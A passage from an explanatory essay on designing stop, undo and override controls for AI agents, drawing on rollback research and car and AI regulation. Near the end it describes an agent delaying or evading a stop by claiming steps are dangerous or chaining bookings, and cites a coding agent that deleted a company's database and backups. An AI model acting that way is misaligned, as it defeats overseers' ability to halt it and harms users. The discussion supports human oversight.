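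Restoring the code works well for edits the agent made with its own editing tools. It does not reverse file changes made by shell commands or most edits by helper agents, and it normally does not reverse changes a person made outside the session. The user may therefore end up with old versions of some files and new versions of others, a small version of Knight's problem.

Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Atomix* that restoring a checkpoint restores an agent's memory but does not reverse a booking or an email. If a traveller restores a checkpoint from before a hotel cancellation, the agent's record will still list the Tuesday room, even though the booking no longer exists. Anyone restoring a checkpoint should therefore also tell the agent what has happened since the checkpoint was saved.

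Work that may be interrupted needs actions that are safe to repeat, which programmers call idempotent. Setting a booking's status to "cancelled" twice has the same result as doing it once, but charging a card twice does not. A service can make charges safe to repeat by accepting an identifier, called an idempotency key, with each request. If a second request has the same key, the service does not charge the card again.

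With such a key, the traveller whose stop arrived during the booking can send the request again. The hotel makes the booking if the first request never arrived, and does not make a second one if the first request succeeded.

The key must stay the same when the software repeats an action and differ between separate actions. Khan suggests using a key that names the intended action, such as the refund for a particular order, or calculating the key from the details of the request. If the framework generates a new key on every attempt, the key no longer protects against duplicates. If two different bookings share a key, the service refuses the second as a duplicate, which is inconvenient but visible.

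Repeatable actions help to finish an interrupted task or find out what happened to it, but they don't help to cancel a traveller's unwanted hotel booking for Thursday.

### Compensating actions

To undo a completed step, the agent needs a compensating action, a new action that cancels the effect of an earlier one. Database researchers described the general method in 1987 under the name "sagas". A saga splits a long transaction into a series of short ones, each paired with an action that reverses it.

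*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) applies this to agents. In its main example, an agent books a flight and a hotel but fails to book a car, leaving the user to pay for a trip that can't go ahead. The system logs every tool call and pairs actions with ones that undo them, such as "bookFlight" with "cancelFlight". After a failure, it first retries and then looks for an alternative. If neither works, it goes backwards through the log and runs each compensating action, using details from the original results, such as a confirmation number. It goes backwards because later actions may depend on earlier ones.

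An ordinary program controls the order of these steps, though it may use a language model to find an alternative or a missing pair. Perera and colleagues report that on complex problems this approach was at least 1.5 to 8 times better, in both time and tokens, than leading methods that rely on a language model for recovery. An ordinary program also seems safer after a human stops the agent, since the person may have stopped it because its judgement was poor.

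The method still has gaps. If the system finds no compensating action for a tool, it assumes that the tool has no side effects. Perera and colleagues acknowledge that this is a simplification, and it would be a bad assumption for a tool that sends emails. If a compensating action fails, the rollback ends with an error message to the user, which can leave the work only partly undone. Once other agents or people have relied on a result, reversing it may also require changes to their work.

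In some pairs of steps, one is also easier to undo than the other. An agent can usually cancel a new booking, perhaps for a fee, but it can't always get back a room that it has given up. In the hotel task, the agent should therefore swap the steps and book Thursday before cancelling Tuesday. If it is stopped in between, the traveller has two rooms and can cancel one. Swapping the steps requires no extra software and may prevent more harm than a sophisticated rollback, but it fails if the hotel does not allow one guest to hold both rooms.

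People should also be able to check an undo before it runs. *POLAR* (2026) criticises existing systems because they let a person audit the sequence of reversing actions only after they run. Grigorev had asked to see a list before the agent deleted anything, but he approved the final command without checking what it now covered.

Many systems offer no undo of any kind. Of the 435 works that *Always-On Agents* classified, only 27 included a rollback mechanism.

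### Holding side effects until a decision

No compensating action can fully undo an email that a client has read. The agent can apologise or send a correction, but the client may already have changed their plans. The only full protection is to delay the email until the rest of the task has passed a check or a person has approved it.

Mohammadi and colleagues' Atomix treats actions differently depending on whether it can reverse them. It makes hotel and flight reservations immediately, because the agent needs real confirmations and the reservations can be cancelled later. It holds emails and money transfers and reports them to the agent as queued. If the whole group of actions succeeds, Atomix sends the emails and transfers. Otherwise, it discards them and cancels the reservations in reverse order.

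In the hotel task, this would mean booking the Thursday room immediately while holding the Tuesday cancellation and the email. If the agent were stopped before it released them, the traveller would still have the original room and perhaps a cancellation fee to pay.

In a test with emails, Atomix released all 500 valid messages and none of the 500 invalid ones. Mohammadi and colleagues also made 30% of tool calls fail in simulated customer service for a shop. Atomix completed 17 of 30 tasks without leaving stray effects, and replaying from a checkpoint completed 16. Six other methods, including compensation without held actions, completed at most 7%. These were technical faults, not human stops, but some came just after an action had taken effect and before the agent received the result, when a human stop would also be awkward.

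*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and Liu, 2026) also holds external actions, and checks the whole sequence before releasing any of them. This can catch steps that look harmless individually but are harmful in combination. The paper reports only modest delay and few extra approvals.

In Khan's simpler solution, a separate program must approve every action. It holds each action until a person decides, and permanently blocks rejected actions, repeats, and anything from a cancelled run. A leftover thread may keep computing, but it can no longer book the room. The program blocked the measured failures in all six frameworks. In 20 simulated customer-service conversations, it allowed all 20 legitimate changes, typically delaying each by about a millisecond.

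An approval gate can stop only actions that pass through it, so it won't stop actions taken through a tool that a developer forgot to connect. It also can't recall a payment it has already released, even if the bank hasn't answered yet. Some payments have two phases: the bank first reserves the money, then transfers it. If the operator approves the first phase and rejects the second, the money stays reserved until someone cancels the reservation.

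Holding an action can cause its own problems. A queued booking does not reserve a room, so the hotel may sell the last one while the traveller decides. Releasing several held actions can also fail partway. For example, a cancellation may succeed but an email may then bounce. Mohammadi and colleagues say that software layered on top of separate services can't ensure that actions across them either all succeed or all fail.

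### Replacing a plan without losing its valid work

Sometimes the person wants to change the task, as when the traveller decides on Wednesday instead of Thursday. Stopping and restarting the agent would waste what it has already read about the hotel and its prices. But no remaining step of the old plan should run.

*Serving a Revisable World* (Zhang, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) addresses this in the server that runs the language model. Aborting a request there does not withdraw output already waiting for delivery. Across 18 aborted requests, 170 tokens (short pieces of text) from the abandoned work still reached the receiving application.

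The RETIRE system gives each version of a plan a number. When the plan changes, the number goes up and the server rejects any output with the old number. RETIRE then brings the old computation to a safe stopping point and works out which part of the processed text is the same for both plans. The new plan starts from that shared part, and the server frees the old plan's remaining memory later. Compared with aborting and starting again, RETIRE cut the median time to the first new token by 17.1%.

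The old plan must lose its authority before the new one takes over its work. If the system copied the work first, it could copy something that the old plan was still changing. It seems sensible to follow the same order when a person takes over, by removing the agent's access to the booking site before the person starts using it.

RETIRE works inside the model server and can't affect a booking request that has already gone to the hotel. It also keeps text because both plans share it, whether or not the text is true, so if the agent misread the hotel's cancellation policy, the mistake carries over to the new plan.

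### Four ways to stop

A stop control could halt the agent immediately, let it finish the current step, undo its work back to a checkpoint, or move it to a safe state, in which the task can be left alone without causing harm. The best choice depends on what the agent has in progress.

| | Reversible work | Irreversible work | Half-finished work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt now | Good, with a clean-up afterwards | Best before the action takes effect, too late afterwards | Risky, unless continuing would do more damage |
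| Finish the current step | Usually acceptable | Only if the person has checked that step | Often best |
| Undo to a checkpoint | Best, if the checkpoint covers every change | Does not work | Good if the first half has a reliable reverse |
| Move to a safe state | Seldom needed | Limits further harm only | Best if finishing and undoing are both unreliable |

Halting immediately is the right default when each further action adds damage, as it did at Knight Capital. It also suits a coding agent that has only edited files, because half-edited files can usually be left for later. Operators should halt the system before they try to undo anything. Knight's staff tried to undo a change while orders were still arriving, so every mistake in the repair immediately produced more trades.

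Telling an agent to finish the current step before stopping helps only if "step" is defined correctly. A single click is too small. In the hotel task, the agent cancels the old booking with one click, and stopping it right after that leaves the user without a booking. Mohammadi and colleagues group actions into the smallest unit whose effects belong together, which here would be the cancellation and the new booking.

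Whether to let the agent finish such a pair depends on how likely the second half is to be wrong. Let H be the cost of being left without a room, F the extra cost of getting rid of a wrong booking, and q the chance that the agent's booking is wrong. Halting costs H. Finishing costs nothing if the booking is right and H + F if it is wrong, so finishing is better when

q < H/(H + F).

If finding another room at short notice costs the traveller $200 and cancelling a wrong booking costs $50, the agent should finish booking unless the chance of a mistake is above 80%. If the booking is non-refundable and costs $600, the threshold falls to 25%. These amounts are invented, but they show why a supervisor who suspects a mistake may still do well to let the agent finish a reversible step, and should be much stricter with an irreversible one.

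A safe state requires more design, because somebody has to define it in advance. For the hotel task, it could be that the traveller has at least one valid room, no request is awaiting a response and no email is waiting to go out. Reaching it may take further actions, such as booking a refundable room to replace the cancelled one, so the stop must allow a few actions while blocking the rest. Where possible, a fixed program should carry out the allowed actions, because the person has just decided to stop the agent.

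## What rules for cars and AI systems require of an override

Regulators have defined a safe state for automated cars, but most software tasks still have no such definition. International rules specify how a car must request a takeover, how long it must wait and what it must do if nobody responds. Rules for AI systems are much less specific. They also seem to conflict with the car rules on one point, because a car may briefly resist its driver in an emergency, while people are supposed to be able to stop an AI agent at any moment.

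### The takeover request and the ten-second wait

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping, a Level 3 system for roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate opposing traffic. The version that took effect on 4 January 2023 allows speeds of up to 130 km/h, up from 60 km/h originally. A car may exceed 60 km/h only if it can change lanes by itself to reach a safe place to stop.

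When the system needs the driver, it issues a takeover request, which the regulation calls a transition demand. The request combines a visual signal with a sound or vibration, and must escalate within four seconds. The system keeps driving in the meantime, but the car's built-in screens must stop showing films or anything else unrelated to driving.

If the driver does not take over, the system must start a "minimum risk manoeuvre", but normally no sooner than ten seconds after the request began. The system switches on the hazard lights and brakes, usually at no more than 4 m/s², to a standstill in the safest place it can reach. The driver can still take over during the manoeuvre.

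The wait gives a slow driver time to respond before the car stops in traffic. The system keeps driving during the wait, so the driver also has less reason to grab the wheel in a hurry, which drivers often had to do in the simulators. The final manoeuvre protects the occupants and other road users if the driver has fallen asleep or fainted.

Under the regulation, drivers may still have less than ten seconds before they reach a hazard. If a truck ahead drops its load, the system must issue the request as soon as it detects the problem, even if the car will reach the debris in four seconds. If the driver does nothing, the system must try to avoid the debris. After a severe failure, it may start the minimum risk manoeuvre immediately.

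The requirement is stricter for events that the system knows about in advance, such as a motorway exit. The request must come early enough for the car to wait and then brake to a stop before reaching the event. At 130 km/h, the car travels 361 metres during a ten-second wait, and braking at 4 m/s² takes another nine seconds and 163 metres. Unless the car slows down during the wait, it must issue the request at least 520 metres before the exit.

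The system must also check continually that the driver could respond. Within the past 30 seconds, it must have detected at least two signs that the driver is available, such as blinking or deliberate head movements. Otherwise it warns the driver and, if the warning has no effect within 15 seconds, issues a takeover request. This should detect a sleeping driver, but it doesn't show that an awake driver knows what is on the road.

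### Preventing accidental overrides

Drivers can also override the system without being asked to take over, and may do it by mistake, for example by bumping the wheel while reaching for a bag. If that switched the system off, the car could be travelling at motorway speed with nobody driving it.

The off switch must therefore require a deliberate action, such as a long or double press, and the system must ensure that the driver is in control of the steering when it switches off. Turning the wheel overrides the system only above a certain force and duration. This threshold depends partly on whether the driver is attentive, which the system can detect by checking if they are looking at the road or the mirrors. Presumably a driver who is looking at a phone has to turn the wheel harder.

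The brake pedal works differently. If the driver brakes harder than the system, the driver's braking takes priority, but the system switches off only if the driver is also holding the wheel. Otherwise it issues a takeover request and keeps steering. This seems sensible, because a driver who stamps on the brake in alarm gets the extra braking without suddenly becoming responsible for the steering.

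Once the system switches off, it may not hand over to another function that continuously steers the car or controls its speed. This keeps drivers from mistaking partial automation for the full system. Automatic emergency braking and similar protections stay on.

### When a car may resist its driver

According to the regulation's introduction, the driver can override the system at any time, but two later clauses limit this. During an emergency manoeuvre, the system may delay switching off "until the imminent collision risk disappeared". It may also weaken or suppress a driver's input if it detects that the input is about to cause a collision.

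The delay prevents a change of control halfway through the manoeuvre. If the driver grabs the wheel while the car is braking hard behind a stopped truck, a system that switched off at once could release the brakes before the driver's foot reached the pedal.

A similar rule for test cars on city streets, allowing the software to suppress a driver's input, might have prevented the Mountain View collision. If the software was tracking the motorcycle, as Waymo says, it could have resisted the driver's steering.

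Both clauses are permissions, so a manufacturer may build a car that always yields to the driver. The permission to delay is also narrow, because a collision risk counts as imminent only if braking at less than 5 m/s² could not prevent the crash. For a car travelling at 130 km/h towards a stationary obstacle, the risk becomes imminent at a distance of about 130 metres. Braking at 5 m/s² from that speed takes about seven seconds, so a delay during emergency braking should not last much longer than that.

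The main danger is a false alarm. If the system brakes hard for a plastic bag, a driver who can see that the road is clear may be unable to cancel the braking before another car hits them from behind. The rule for a single case applies here with q as the chance that the emergency manoeuvre is a mistake. Resisting the driver is justified if

q·r·Lf < (1 − q)·d·Ld.

This is plausible if false alarms are rare and a sudden grab at the wheel is dangerous. But the simulator experiments give no value for d, so the permission is based more on engineering judgement than on measurement.

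The United Nations rules provide some outside checks on that judgement. A manufacturer must demonstrate its controls to an independent testing service before the car gets approval, and the car must carry a recorder that makes it possible to reconstruct how the system and the driver interacted.

### Newer car rules and the driver's liability

In June 2026, a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Meeting reports reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) say that the drafts rely less on pass/fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, monitoring of cars in use, and a safety case (an argument, with evidence, that the system is safe). A manufacturer would therefore presumably have to justify how long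 it gives people to take over, not just allow a fixed number of seconds.

*The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the automotive security company AUTOCRYPT, describes the rules for driving systems that rely on a person to resume control. The system must check that the person is ready before transferring control. If nobody responds, the car must bring itself to a safe state.

The drafters also appear to have debated when a system may resist its user. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2025) lists a proposal to amend a "provision on suppression of controls" in the May 2025 draft. On 30 July, a notice from the United Nations (2026) opened a six-month period for objections to the new UN regulation, so the regulation cannot take effect before the end of January 2027.

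Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* adds rules on criminal liability. Each takeover request starts a "transition period", by the end of which the person must take control. The Act does not set the length of this period in seconds. 39 Essex Chambers' *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024* notes that the car must give a further signal when the period ends and deal safely with a person who has not responded.

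While the car is driving itself, the person in position to take control generally commits no offence through the way it drives. This immunity ends when the transition period after the car's request to take over ends, whether or not the person has taken over. But it still applies if the offence results from the car's failure to deal safely with an unresponsive user. A defendant who relies on the immunity must usually prove that the transition period had not ended, so the car's record of when it issued the request could decide a case. These sections of the Act were not yet in force when it became law.

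A person who takes over before the period ends becomes the driver and is responsible for what they do next. They remain protected from liability for what the car did earlier, unless the offence also results from their own driving falling below the standard of a careful and competent driver "in the circumstances". A court could take those circumstances to include having had only two seconds to understand a situation the car created.

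The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* therefore makes it legally safer to leave the car in control until it requests a takeover. This could discourage precautionary takeovers like the one in Mountain View, but also useful ones like those that seem to have prevented collisions in Phoenix. The effect may be small, since a driver who expects a crash is unlikely to think about criminal law.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

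Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI systems to make effective human oversight possible. High-risk uses include hiring, assessing creditworthiness and running critical infrastructure. The person overseeing the system must be able to decide not to use it, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. They must also be able to intervene in its operation or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

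The EU has postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Article 14 does not apply directly to cars, which come under separate vehicle legislation.

Article 14 does not specify how much time the person needs. This hardly matters for a system that ranks job applications, since a recruiter can usually wait a day before acting on the ranking. However, an electricity grid operator may need several minutes to understand a fault but have only seconds to respond. The Act requires oversight to suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the context, so developers and the organisations that use their systems have to work out how much time is appropriate.

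The rules also let the person decide when to intervene. Article 14 requires developers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, but has no matching requirement about needless overrides. An employer could therefore train its staff to distrust a system and end up with more disruptions like those that occurred in He and colleagues' experiment when people edited a good plan.

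Article 14 also does not define a safe state for a software agent. For example, if an agent is stopped after cancelling one hotel room but before booking another, the article doesn't specify whether it may finish the booking. A private traveller's booking agent would probably not count as high-risk anyway, so the article would not cover it.

Feng and colleagues propose regulating agents' user interfaces directly, with evaluators such as national AI safety institutes checking that each required control works as it should. Such tests would be valuable because an inspector who checked only whether a control existed could miss that it didn't work. All six agent frameworks that Khan tested had a way to cancel, but let an action take effect after a cancellation.

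### The Singapore principle of interruptibility

More detailed guidance on agents came out of an international meeting on AI safety in Singapore in May 2026. More than 100 people from AI companies, universities, government institutes and civil society contributed to the guidance, which isn't law. It includes a principle of interruptibility, which means that people can safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point. The agent must not be able to tamper with the mechanisms that allow this.

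Developers should therefore build these controls outside the agent's own reasoning, with system privileges that the agent lacks. If a stop button only sent the agent a message, the agent might misinterpret or ignore it. A control that cuts off the agent's access to its tools doesn't depend on how the agent responds.

The guidance also favours graduated intervention. An operator might first slow or pause the agent, then isolate it from sensitive resources, and shut it down completely only if necessary. The organisation that deploys the agent sets the thresholds according to its risk tolerance and the severity of the problem. Whoever controls the environment the agent runs in is responsible for reversing its effects where necessary.

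The decision rule for a single case shows why graduated overrides make sense. With equal losses, the threshold for q is d/(r + d). If a brief pause to check rescues 30% of failing runs and ruins 2% of good ones, the pause is worthwhile once q exceeds about 6%. If a complete shutdown prevents 90% of the damage from a failing run but ends every good one, q must exceed 53%. These rates are invented. Few deployers have measured their own, so many will have to set their first thresholds largely by guesswork.

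| | United Nations lane-keeping rules | Article 14 | Singapore guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for a person to respond | Normally at least 10 seconds before the car starts to stop itself | Not specified | Not specified |
| When to intervene | On request, or when the driver chooses | The overseer decides | The deployer sets thresholds |
| Accidental overrides | The system must guard against them | Not addressed | Not addressed |
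| Safe end state | Standstill in the safest reachable place | Required but not defined | Depends on the task, with effects reversed where necessary |
| Delaying a person's override | Allowed briefly in an emergency | Not addressed | People can intervene at any point |

### Whether an agent may delay a stop

There is a strong case for letting a car delay handing over control, because the car keeps moving whatever the driver does and an immediate handover could cause a crash. The system can estimate the danger from speeds and distances, and the emergency is over within seconds. There is also little risk that a lane-keeping system would misuse this permission, since nobody designs it to pursue goals beyond the drive.

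An agent that works with files or websites can usually pause, so it has less need to delay a stop. It could also abuse permission to do so. If an agent may finish any step that would be dangerous to interrupt, and decides for itself which steps those are, it could avoid being stopped by describing every step that way. It could even make the description true by always starting a new booking before completing the last one.

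If developers reward the agent in training for finishing tasks, and claims about unfinished work keep its runs going, training could reinforce such claims even without anything like a wish to survive. A person who presses stop has often already lost confidence in the agent's judgement, so the agent's opinion that stopping would be dangerous is weak evidence.

With software, even a short delay can allow serious damage. The coding agent that deleted PocketOS's database and backups took about nine seconds, so a ten-second delay would have let it finish. At Knight Capital, ten seconds of trading cost about $1.7 million on average.

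Stopping an agent immediately can also cause harm, such as leaving the traveller without a hotel room. Designers could avoid this without letting the agent continue, by having the stop immediately end the agent's freedom to act while a separate mechanism decides whether to complete or reverse the interrupted step.

### Letting a separate mechanism decide

Khan's approval gate, a program that must approve each of the agent's actions, could be extended to do this. When the person presses stop, the gate would block all new actions from the agent. It would then search its log for kinds of half-finished work that people had listed in advance, such as a cancelled room without a replacement. If it found any, it would use a fixed procedure to complete or reverse the work within a time limit, then show the person the result.

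An agent would gain nothing by exaggerating the danger, because the gate would rely on its own log. But the agent could gain a little by repeatedly starting linked steps, because the gate might complete any that were open when the stop came. With 50 half-made bookings, that could mean 50 more actions after the stop, so the gate should limit how many linked steps can be open at once.

Cases in which the second half of the step is the mistake are harder to handle. The traveller may have pressed stop because the agent chose the wrong hotel, which the gate can't determine from its log. The person therefore needs a way to prevent the gate from completing the step, such as pressing stop again. If the completing action is irreversible, the gate should not take it without the person's approval.

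The gate must also run where the agent cannot change the gate's list, log or time limit, as the Singapore principle requires. The gate could still have faults of its own, but the time limit would at least prevent a fault in its clean-up procedure from prolonging the stop indefinitely.

Some agents are more like the car because their surroundings keep moving. If an agent is steering a warehouse robot carrying a heavy load, cutting the power at once could make the robot drop it. A brief delay could prevent that, but a separate controller can measure the robot's speed and load and bring it to a stop without input from the agent.

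The gate would work least well where finding a safe stopping point takes as much skill as the task itself. An agent halfway through moving a company's customer records to a new database may have made hundreds of interdependent changes, which no short list could cover. A second AI model could judge whether to delay the stop, but it might make the same mistakes as the agent or be misled by the agent's notes. For such tasks, it seems better to stop the agent immediately and accept some damage. Developers can reduce that damage by having the agent work on a copy of the database until a person approves the switch.
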